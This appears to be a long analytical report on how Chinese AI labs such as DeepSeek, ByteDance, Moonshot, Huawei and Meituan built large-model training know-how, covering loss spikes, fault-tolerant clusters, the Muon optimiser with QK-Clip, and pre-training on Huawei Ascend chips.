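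The engineers call the principles behind both remedies "insufficiently understood" and hope that other researchers will study them. They could, however, explain how they had fixed another problem before the run. V4 connects its layers by a method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, which replaces the single running total with several and mixes them between layers. In DeepSeek's tests, training with many such layers was often unstable. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10% at each of V4-Pro's 61 layers, they would end up about 335 times too large. DeepSeek therefore allowed only mixtures that work like averages, which cannot enlarge the numbers.

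Nobody else has a full explanation of loss spikes either. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists their cause in large runs as an open problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) points out that remedies can steady a run without revealing what was wrong. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers fed the text from just before spikes to other saved copies of the model. The spikes did not come back, so bad text alone could not have caused them.

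V3 had trained smoothly, but the settings that suited it were not enough to keep V4 stable. V4 had more than twice as many parameters, a new optimiser and a new attention design. The V4 team was better prepared to investigate, because it had rewritten its software so that repeating a step gave exactly the same result. This makes it easier to find the calculation that caused a spike. DeepSeek has also published both remedies in enough detail for others to copy, but nobody knows which other models they will help.

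### Do published successes hide the failures?

Companies usually write papers about models that worked, so DeepSeek's papers probably make its progress look easier than it was, and they clearly make it look cheaper. To test 8-bit training, for example, its engineers trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. If both versions had V2's 21 billion active parameters, the test took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 8% of the compute used to pre-train V3 and about four-fifths of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

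DeepSeek had the capacity for many such tests. An and colleagues measured 2.2 × 10^14 operations a second on each Fire-Flyer chip. At half that speed, the whole cluster could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times as much as V3's pre-training used. The share used for language models is not public. Renting the 2,048 H800s for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, so the $5.6 million figure is a poor guide to what repeating DeepSeek's work would cost another company.

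The papers do mention some failures. For example, DeepSeek designed a number format for sending data between chips and found it more accurate than the standard 8-bit ones, but dropped it because converting the numbers could add 50–100% to the time. The company also reports that training became unstable when it scaled the values passing through the model in the same large blocks as the parameters. But it has published nothing like Tsinghua's log for GLM-130B, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts V3 took.

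Companies that failed with similar clusters may have published nothing, which makes DeepSeek's success weaker evidence that any able team with enough chips could have done the same. Such unreported failures would not weaken the case that DeepSeek did its own engineering.

Undisclosed help would be a more serious problem for the case. DeepSeek's engineers cite the papers they used and mention advice from AMD and Nvidia, but a technical report would seldom record a tip from a friend at another lab or what a new recruit learned in an earlier job. The small steps between models and the solutions built around particular chips suggest that DeepSeek did much of the engineering itself, but they can't show where every idea came from.

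## What did ByteDance and Moonshot work out for themselves?

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, started from published work by researchers outside China and solved problems it did not cover. ByteDance learned to keep about 10,000 chips working on one model for months. Moonshot found a way to keep a new optimiser stable on a model with a trillion parameters. Researchers outside China have since built on some of Moonshot's work, but there is much less sign that they have adopted ByteDance's.

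### MegaScale on 12,288 chips

By September 2023, ByteDance had a cluster of more than 10,000 A100-generation Nvidia chips. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the training software the company wrote for it. ByteDance built this software on Megatron-LM, the open Nvidia code that Meta and Tsinghua had also used. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports reaching 52% of peak speed on 3,072 chips. Larger clusters usually run further below peak speed, because each chip gets a smaller share of the batch and has less to calculate between exchanges of data.

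ByteDance compared MegaScale with Megatron on a model the size of GPT-3. Megatron's utilisation fell from 48.7% on 3,072 chips to 41.2% on 12,288, while MegaScale's fell from 59.1% to 55.2%. On the larger cluster, MegaScale could process GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens in 1.75 days, compared with 2.37 for Megatron. Meta's 41% utilisation for Llama 3 is not directly comparable, because Meta used H100s, which calculate faster and so are harder to keep busy.

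The engineers also added their changes one at a time on 256 chips, where utilisation rose from 47.7% to 65.3%.

| Change | Gain (percentage points) | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Running the two halves of each layer at once, and letting tokens attend only to nearby text | 5.6 | Published models |
| Moving data while the chips calculate | 6.2 | ByteDance's extensions of known methods |
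| Faster code for basic operations | 1.7 | Partly published |
| Better data loading and removal of disruptive code | 1.1 | Mainly ByteDance |
| Larger batches, using an optimiser called LAMB | 3.0 | Published |

About half the gain came from changing the model or the optimiser, so the comparison with Megatron overstates how much better ByteDance ran the same calculation. ByteDance tested these changes on a 13-billion-parameter model and found that they did not raise the loss.

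Other problems became serious only on a large cluster. Before a run starts, the software must set up groups of chips that will exchange data. With standard tools, this took over 17 minutes on 2,048 chips, partly because every chip waited for all the others after setting up each group. ByteDance removed most of the waiting and replaced a slow program that kept track of the chips. The setup then took under 5 seconds on 2,048 chips and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000. This saves time whenever a run restarts after a failure, because each restart repeats the setup.

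Finding out why a run is slow can take a lot of investigation. In one case, utilisation kept falling as training went on, although the chips' calculations took no longer than before. The delay had to come from communication, but the network was as fast as ever. The engineers concluded that some chips were starting the last exchange of gradients late and making the rest wait. They ran a smaller test and traced the lateness to irregular pauses in the program, such as pauses to clear unused data from memory. Removing the code responsible stopped the decline.

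In a production run of several weeks on more than 10,000 chips, training restarted over 100 times. The software handled more than 90% of the faults automatically, and the cluster spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

### Finding and replacing faulty machines

MegaScale still needed engineers to investigate many of the less obvious faults. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a later system, ByteRobust, that automates more of this work. It removes suspect machines quickly instead of first establishing what is wrong with them, because thousands of healthy chips stand idle in the meantime. The main steps are:

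1. Small programs check each server's network links every 30 seconds, its chips every 10 and its operating system every 2. Without these checks, the training software may take about 10 minutes to notice a failure.
2. If the evidence points to one machine, the system removes it. Otherwise, it pauses the run and tests the chips and their connections.
3. If every test passes, it restarts the run, since the fault may have been temporary.
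4. If the run fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If that fails too, it looks for a machine that is silently producing wrong numbers.

For this last search, the system groups the machines in two different ways and has each group repeat a small version of the job. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first way groups consecutive numbers, and the group 12–15 produces the error. The second groups numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces the error. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which ByteDance says is the usual case.

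Jobs that hang without an error message need a different test. ByteRobust checks which line of code each process has reached. Most healthy machines will be at the same point, so it flags the others as possibly faulty and removes the whole group they belong to. In one large job, a group had eight machines, of which typically only one or two were faulty. In one case, the system removed six machines and training continued without them. Engineers tested the six for several days before finding that two had defective chips.

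The system recovers quickly because it keeps spare machines that have already started up and passed their tests. Four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines, except on about one day in a hundred. The system can also copy the model's state to other servers after every training step, which slows training by less than 1%. It holds non-urgent code changes for up to a day so that it can make them during the next failure.

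### How much of the time was useful

ByteDance used ByteRobust to train a model of more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 chips for three months. The running average of the share of time spent on useful training peaked at 97%, then fell slightly when a new feature for long texts caused crashes and the hardware began to fail more often. This figure counts slow training as useful, so it does not measure utilisation.

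Wan and colleagues list 175 interruptions that the system resolved during this run, or about one every 12 hours. They also report 38,236 explicit failures over three months. These cannot all have come from this run, and the total probably covers all 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform.

A mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion parameters was harder to train than the ordinary model. In one month on the same cluster, the system resolved 125 interruptions, about one every six hours. Changing the code or undoing earlier changes accounted for 36% of these, compared with 18% for the ordinary model. ByteDance explains that the community had already optimised ordinary models well, but mixture-of-experts models needed many custom programs. The company therefore did more of its own engineering where it had less public code to rely on.

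The engineers began both runs with a simple version of the code and improved it as training went on. By the end, utilisation was 1.25 times its starting level for the ordinary model and 1.58 times for the mixture of experts. Few teams have the large cluster needed to learn this way.

Silent errors remain difficult even for ByteDance. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of them. When a calculation produced an invalid number, recovery took 71 minutes on average, compared with 93 seconds for the most common kind of chip error.

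ByteDance used Nvidia's code and several published methods, but Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier reports on large models mostly left out the systems behind them. The company had to develop its own diagnostic methods, and its record of failures shows that it developed them on real runs. As with DeepSeek, the company could have had help that the papers don't disclose.

### Muon, an optimiser from outside China

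Moonshot's best-known contribution concerns the optimiser. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter's step separately, according to the size of its recent gradients. In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues published an alternative, Muon, which works on a whole table of parameters at once.

The gradient for such a table is a mixture of patterns, some much stronger than others. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that Muon replaces the gradient with a version in which all the patterns have about the same strength. If one pattern has strength 10 and another 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the model 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves it equally far along both.

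Moonshot first used Muon on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts that it trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) summarises the two changes the company made. One was weight decay, a standard method that keeps pulling parameters gently towards zero. The other corrected the size of the steps. Without a correction, the typical change to each number in a table is proportional to

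1/√(length of the table's longer side)

so the numbers in a table 4,096 long would move half as far as those in a table 1,024 long. Moonshot multiplied each step by 0.2 × √(longer side), which makes the typical change 0.2 in every table, before the learning rate is applied. This is close to what AdamW produces. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon then learned substantially more than AdamW from the same amount of compute and text.

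### Why attention scores exploded, and QK-Clip

Muon became unstable when Moonshot tried it on larger models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the company's trillion-parameter model, traces the instability to attention. Each token has a list of numbers called a query, which the model multiplies by an earlier token's key to score how relevant that earlier token is. The model then turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. Very large scores can make the model ignore all but one token and destabilize training.

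In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the highest scores soon passed 1,000. Moonshot says that scores at this level usually bring loss spikes and sometimes make a run diverge. The model produces queries and keys from two separate tables of weights, so if the weights in both tables double, the scores quadruple. Moonshot's experiments establish that scores exploded more often with Muon, but not why. A plausible reason is that Muon makes large changes to every pattern in a table, including those that AdamW would hardly change.

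Two remedies already existed, but neither suited Moonshot. One caps the scores after the model has calculated them, but does not stop the queries and keys from growing. The other rescales every query and key to a standard size. It does not work with the compressed attention that Moonshot adopted from DeepSeek for K2, because the model never rebuilds the full keys when it generates text.

Its own solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, the software finds the highest score in each attention head. If that score is above 100, it calculates

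factor = 100 / highest score

and multiplies both sets of weights by √factor. Suppose the highest score is 400. The factor is 100/400 = 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the software halves the query weights and the key weights. The same tokens would then score 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100.

K2 needed one exception because all the heads in its compressed attention share the part of the key that records a token's position. Shrinking that part to lower one head's scores would also change the other heads' scores, so the software leaves it alone and multiplies the matching part of the query by the whole factor, 0.25 in this example. It also corrects only the heads whose scores are too high, which Moonshot found were a small minority.

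Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and reports no loss spikes. It plots the loss at every step without smoothing, but leaves out the very beginning. The highest attention scores stayed at the cap of 100 for roughly the first 30% of training, then fell on their own. The run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, nearly as much as DeepSeek's V3. K2 is good evidence that Muon with QK-Clip can be stable at that size. It is weaker evidence that QK-Clip kept the run stable, because nobody has trained K2 without it and V3 trained smoothly without QK-Clip.

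### What Kimi K2 and K3 owe to DeepSeek

K2's design is close to V3's. Both have 61 layers and compressed attention, and both send each token to eight chosen experts and one that processes every token. Moonshot used its own experiments to decide what to change. It found that adding experts lowered the loss even when the number active per token stayed the same. It estimated that reaching the same loss takes 1.15 times less compute with 48 experts for every active one than with 32, the ratio in V3.

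Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads in K2 from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2% but required 83% more computation to generate text from very long inputs. Long inputs mattered more to Moonshot because it wanted K2 to work as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools.

Moonshot also had some data know-how of its own. It used a language model to reword good text, so that K2 could learn from the same facts several times without seeing the same sentences. In a test, an early version of K2 answered 28.9% of short factual questions correctly after training on ten rewrites, and 23.8% after training on the original text ten times.

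The larger Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can take up to a million tokens of input.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 896 |
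| Chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Experts per chosen expert | 32 | 48 | 56 |

K3 moves further from DeepSeek's design. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes its two main changes. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and calculation that long inputs need, and Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. Moonshot itself estimates that K3's design, data and training methods together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, measured by how much a model improves for a given amount of compute. This combined figure does not show how much each change contributed.

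Moonshot developed only part of K3's architecture itself, although the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* calls it "self-developed". According to an independent summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, one layer in four uses a version of the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced. K3's expert layers, which Moonshot calls Stable LatentMoE, also share a name with a design in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a study that tested optimisers on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The shared name suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show which team had the idea first.

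### Do Chinese labs wait for DeepSeek?

Some people in the industry think Chinese labs depend on DeepSeek much more than this. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an AI Proem newsletter article written after a week of conversations in Beijing, cites a person at a leading lab who says that Chinese base models are often built on DeepSeek's open releases. The examples given are Kimi K2.5, supposedly built on V3, and Zhipu's GLM-5, supposedly built on V3.2. Another person describes a belief inside their organisation that waiting for DeepSeek's next model could achieve more than months of experiments.

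The newsletter presents these claims as unverified, and "built on" could mean several things. K2 clearly borrowed V3's design, but it is not V3 with further training. It has a different number of experts and attention heads, and Moonshot reports pre-training it on 15.5 trillion tokens with its own version of Muon. AI Proem also notes that K2.5 started from K2's parameters and was then trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Moonshot would have had no reason to pay for either run if it had only been waiting for DeepSeek.

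K3 fits the theory even less well. It came out about three months after DeepSeek's V4, which left little time to design and train a model of that size around V4. Moonshot had also published an earlier model with Kimi Delta Attention in 2025. The claim about GLM-5 is harder to judge. Zhipu's description of its reinforcement learning system shows that the company did serious engineering after pre-training, but not where its base model's design came from.

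Model designs evidently spread faster among Chinese labs than the skill of training them. By publishing V3's architecture, DeepSeek saved Moonshot many experiments on how to arrange the layers. But it could not tell Moonshot how to keep Muon stable with that architecture, because V3 had not used Muon. ByteDance's influence on other labs is harder to see. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on a model it trained on its Ascend chips, cites MegaScale, and *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) uses ByteRobust as its baseline. These references show that other engineers read ByteDance's papers, but not that they adopted its methods.

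### Use of Chinese methods abroad

Muon at large scale has the strongest evidence of adoption outside China. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a related optimiser, cited Moonlight as its example of Muon's success, but concluded that on a model as large as Llama 3, Moonshot's software would repeat too much calculation if engineers split the model the way Meta had. A year later, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reported that Muon did at least as well as AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and on another with 72 billion. These results support Moonshot's claim that Muon learns efficiently, but they don't test it at K2's scale, because the runs used only up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of what K2 took.

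*Complex KDA* (2026), a study by academics using European funding and supercomputers, analyses and extends Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. The American company Arcee cites both K2 and the 2025 attention paper in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), but citing them does not prove that Arcee used either. QK-Clip is useful to fewer labs, because a lab with ordinary attention can rescale its queries and keys instead. Closed labs may also use these methods without saying so.

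Researchers outside China invented the Muon optimiser, Moonshot worked out how to use it on a very large model, and others abroad then built on what Moonshot had published. Researchers abroad can build on Chinese work partly because Chinese labs publish so much. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Lily Ottinger recalled researchers in China telling her that they had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria was more cynical and suspected that some labs would rather keep their models closed.

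*Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot's success with Muon depended on a "subtle alignment" of circumstances. Muon needs a whole table of parameters at once, which is awkward when the software has divided the table among many chips. Earlier versions of PyTorch and Megatron happened to divide the optimiser's data in a way that left most tables whole, but later versions do not. K2's many small experts also kept most of its tables small, and Moonshot's way of splitting the model spread Muon's extra work across the chips with little communication. A team that copied Moonshot's published algorithm into newer software, or used it on a model with larger tables, could find that it ran much more slowly without knowing why.

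## Can Chinese labs train large models on Chinese chips?

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the delivery company Meituan, have reported pre-training large models from start to finish on Chinese chips. Their accounts are detailed and mostly consistent, although outsiders cannot check many of the figures. In mid-2026, other leading Chinese labs still seemed to rely on Nvidia for pre-training and to use Chinese chips mainly for inference (running a finished model).

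### Why Ascend is a useful test

DeepSeek and ByteDance learned to train on Nvidia chips, which American labs also use, so an experienced recruit or a tip from abroad could have helped them. Such help is harder to get for Huawei's Ascend chips, because no foreign lab is known to have trained a frontier model on them. Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that American export rules effectively blacklist Chinese AI hardware worldwide. Anyone who knows how to keep thousands of Ascend chips working on one model almost certainly learned it in China.

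This applies only to the know-how that depends on the chip. A lab can take its scaling laws, data mixture and most of its model design from work on Nvidia chips. Engineers outside China have also made non-Nvidia chips work for training, including Google's own and the Intel chips at Argonne. A Chinese lab that is new to Huawei's Ascend chips can ask Huawei for help, so its success may involve know-how transferred within China.

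### What changes with the chip

Engineers who move a training run to a different chip must first replace its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most existing kernels depend on CUDA, software that Nvidia introduced in 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often called CANN unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their code. The engineers' help made up for gaps in the documentation, as personal contact did for the builders of the TEA laser.

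Teams that move to Huawei's chips also have to use HCCL, Huawei's software for moving data between chips. Blablová and Rahman list a link speed of 392 gigabytes a second for the Ascend 910B, about the same as the H800's. An Ascend team therefore has to deal with slow links, as DeepSeek did on the H800, but with less mature software.

Numerical differences are harder to notice. Because bfloat16 rounds its results, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results, and engineers have to work out whether a difference is harmless rounding or a bug.

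A new type of chip also fails in unfamiliar ways. Blablová and Rahman say that Chinese chips tended to have many defects, which makes a large run harder.

### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra

Huawei had trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021, but that model saw too little text to show much. *Pangu Ultra*, which Huawei published in April 2025, describes a much more substantial run. The model has 135 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule, this took

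6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

or about three times as much as DeepSeek's V3. The chips' memory of 64 gigabytes matches the 910B, for which Blablová and Rahman give a peak of 376 trillion operations a second. If they were 910Bs, the run would have taken at least eleven weeks at the utilisation of 52% that Huawei reports.

Much of the engineering went into reducing the time chips spent waiting. Huawei split the layers into 8 groups and each layer across 8 chips, then ran 128 copies of this arrangement, using 8,192 chips in total (8 × 8 × 128). As in Inspur's Yuan, the chips in each group spend part of every batch waiting for the other groups. A batch of 2,048 texts gave each copy only 16 texts, so with 8 groups the chips would have waited for 7/(7 + 16), or about 30%, of the time. Huawei therefore gave each chip six small groups of layers from different parts of the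 model instead of one large group. Each step took a sixth as long, so the next chip could start sooner, and the waiting fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia published this method in 2021, and Huawei used Nvidia's open Megatron code alongside its own software for Ascend. Balancing the groups carefully brought utilisation to 43%. Kernels written for Ascend and a few other changes raised it to over 52%. One of these kernels breaks a large multiplication into parts, so a chip can send the first results to neighbouring chips while it calculates the rest.

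The other main problem was stability. The model has 94 layers, and the GLM-130B team had found that the running total of the layers' outputs can grow too large in a deep model. Huawei began with sandwich normalisation, a method from Tsinghua's image generator CogView, which rescales each output to a standard size before adding it to the total. The total can still grow, because the sum of 94 unrelated outputs of standard size is typically √94, or about 9.7, times as large as one output. Huawei therefore divided the initial size of each output by √94. It also started the parameters at smaller random values than usual, which improved most test scores in a trial.

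Huawei reports no loss spikes in the whole run. It did not train the full model without these changes, but it ran smaller comparisons. A 13-billion-parameter model had large spikes with the usual arrangement and a much smoother loss with Huawei's. A narrow 94-layer model still had spikes with ordinary sandwich normalisation, but trained smoothly after Huawei scaled the outputs for depth. These trials are good evidence that the method works. However, the spikes came from the model's depth, so this part of the know-how probably has little to do with Ascend.

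Some of the test results look odd. The pre-trained model scored 99% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning on which DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model both scored about 89%. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 61%, while the other two scored at least 86%. One possible reason is that Huawei's training data included questions similar to those in some of the tests. The scores therefore don't reliably show how well the run compares with one on Nvidia chips.

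### Fitting a mixture of experts to Ascend

A month later, Huawei described a harder run in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model's design is close to DeepSeek-V3's, with compressed attention memory and the same numbers of layers, attention heads and experts.

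Huawei reached this design partly by simulation. Its engineers narrowed the choice to about 10,000 designs and used software to predict how fast each would run on the Ascend 910B. The software predicted that one training step of the final model would take 15.5 seconds, about 10% less than the actual 17.2. But the error seems to have been similar for every design, so the simulator could still rank them. The results favoured a model slightly wider than DeepSeek's, because the 910B calculates quickly compared with how fast it moves data, and a wider model gives it more to calculate. The chip's main calculating unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the engineers recommend tables whose sides are multiples of 256. Such tables still divide into whole blocks after being split across chips.

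Huawei then raised utilisation from 18.9%, on about 4,000 chips, to 30.0%. The table converts its reported gains into utilisation after each change.

| Change | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Saving memory by recalculating or moving out only selected results | 21.9% |
| Moving data while the chips calculate | 24.3% |
| Sending instructions to the chips faster | 28.2% |
| Merging small operations into single kernels | 30.0% |

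The largest gain came from reducing delays in the ordinary processors that send instructions to the AI chips. When one processor fell behind, its chips had to wait. Different servers fell behind at different moments, so the delays spread through the cluster. ByteDance had found a similar problem on Nvidia chips, where irregular pauses in its program slowed every machine. The general problem was therefore publicly known, but Huawei had to find where its own software caused the delays.

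Huawei started from the same idea as DeepSeek's DualPipe, which is to move data while the chips calculate, but designed a schedule that does not need a second copy of the parameters. Huawei reports that with this schedule, 95% of the main communication took place during calculation.

Some teams limit how many tokens each expert can take and drop the rest, which then skip that layer's experts. Under the same limit, the share of tokens dropped rose unexpectedly with model size, from about 6% in a trial model with 20 billion parameters to about 8% in the 718-billion one. Huawei decided not to drop any. Instead, its software predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips to even out the work, which improved utilisation by about a tenth.

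Utilisation of 30% is not far below the 34% that the usual rule gives for DeepSeek-V3, but it hides how slow each chip was. Huawei reports a speed of 1.46 million tokens a second:

Pangu Ultra MoE: 1.46 million ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 240 tokens per chip per second

DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 9.6 billion chip-seconds ≈ 1,540 tokens per chip per second

Each H800 therefore processed about six times as many tokens as each Ascend chip, on a model with nearly as many active parameters. The H800's peak speed is less than three times the 910B's, so peak speed explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and better utilisation probably explain some of the rest. At Huawei's speed, 6,000 Ascend chips would need 117 days to process the text that took DeepSeek 54 days with 2,048 H800s.

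### Huawei's interest and the Qwen dispute

Huawei sells Ascend chips, so it has a strong interest in showing that they can train large models. The papers explain the methods in enough detail for other engineers to judge them, and figures such as the waiting times match the usual formula. But they cover speed far more than hardware failures or abandoned attempts, and the utilisation figures are Huawei's own.

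In July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built another model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group measured how widely the attention parameters varied in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that the model was not based on further training of another company's model and that Huawei had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

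A high correlation does not prove the accusation, because models with similar designs and training methods might develop similar patterns. If the accusation is true, Pangu Pro still shows that Huawei could train on Ascend, but not that it had pre-trained this model from random parameters. The comparison did not include the two Ultra models, but the accusation is still a reason to look for evidence from companies that do not sell the chips.

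### DeepSeek's reported failure in 2025

The best-known evidence against Ascend is an August 2025 Financial Times article. Citing anonymous sources, it reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help train the next model, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The article does not give enough technical detail to show what went wrong.

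By Huawei's account, it had already finished Pangu Ultra by then, so large runs on Ascend were possible. Even with Huawei's help, DeepSeek evidently could not repeat this in the time it had. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had written much of its own software for Nvidia's chips, including some of V3's code in a low-level language that only those chips use. This had made V3 fast but left DeepSeek with more to rewrite than a lab that used standard code. The visiting engineers knew Ascend, but presumably not DeepSeek's software. DeepSeek also had less reason to persist because it could fall back on its Nvidia chips.

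### Small models, post-training and inference

News reports often describe a model as "trained on Chinese chips" when the chips were used only for the easier part of the work. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, post-training and inference. Shen wrote in mid-June 2026 that nobody knew of a top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips. The table applies this distinction to the main claims.

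| Model | Parameters | Work on Chinese chips | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | All stages of training | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | All stages of training | Huawei |
| GLM-Image | 16 billion | All training of a small image model | Zhipu |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | Post-training by another team | Shenzhen government |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | All stages of training, and inference | Meituan |
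| DeepSeek-V5 | Not known | Pre-training, planned | Unnamed industry sources |

The claim that a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek-V4 dates from June 2026. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes it to the Shenzhen government and says the team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published the following month, also describes post-training V4 models on Ascend. In both cases, the training could change all the parameters, not just a small added set. At 16 bytes per parameter, training 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 26 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of 200 such chips, before the model processes any text. The team therefore had to split the model across many chips and keep them exchanging data.

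But post-training can be very short. It took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. A short run gives hardware little time to fail and small numerical errors little time to build up. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) treated the result as progress but added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

Zhipu's claim about GLM-Image appears in a job advertisement. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance post involved speeding up inference with CUDA, so the company was still using Nvidia chips. Another gave priority to people with experience of Ascend chips or those made by Cambricon, also a Chinese company. Wu and her co-authors guessed that Chinese labs often used domestic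 chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. GLM-Image was an exception because it was, by their estimate, 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest models.

Job advertisements show what skills a company wants, but not how many chips of each kind it uses, and the study calls its conclusion a best guess. In its sample, technical jobs at Chinese labs required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Among posts that state a figure, the averages were 3.4 and 5.5 years. Chinese labs therefore seem to train many of their engineers themselves. They may have little choice with Ascend chips, since few people have used them for large runs.

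Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics chips, has also claimed a training run on its own hardware, though like Huawei it has an interest in the result.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 on 24 April 2026. GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026) cited industry sources saying that Meituan had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan confirmed this when it released the full model on 30 June, six days after the Epoch study came out.

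Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens of text, according to the model's official description, *LongCat-2.0*. The run therefore took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro did. According to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), the cluster had over 50,000 chips, and LongCat-2.0 is the largest model yet to complete its training on Chinese-made chips.

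Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips is probably the best evidence that a Chinese lab other than Huawei can pre-train a large model on such chips. Meituan does not sell AI chips, although it may still benefit from appearing to support a national goal. The company did not name the chipmaker, according to Reuters' *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. But *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, says Meituan's engineers improved how the system handled errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication software, so the chips were very probably Ascend.

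According to the same article, Meituan cut the average daily failure rate by over 70% by handling these errors, restarting automatically after faults and letting training continue when the number of chips changed. Meituan also wrote kernels that give exactly the same result every time, then checked that repeated calculations matched to the last digit. It raised the precision of some important calculations and changed how the chips add up each other's results. A team would expect to need numerical fixes like these on an unfamiliar chip.

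Meituan says its cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. If all 50,000 chips took part, that is about 230 tokens per chip per second, close to the 240 Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* gives utilisation as over 30%, also close to Huawei's figure. By the usual rule, the whole cluster did about as much useful calculation as 10,000 H800s would at DeepSeek's efficiency. Meituan made up for slower chips by using five times as many, but a larger cluster has more failures to recover from.

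Meituan says the run had "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". This may be partly because the company had practised on an earlier model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a run of more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days that already used exactly repeatable calculations and several methods for preventing instability. LongCat-2.0 also builds on other labs' published work. For example, its attention method is a modified version of one from DeepSeek.

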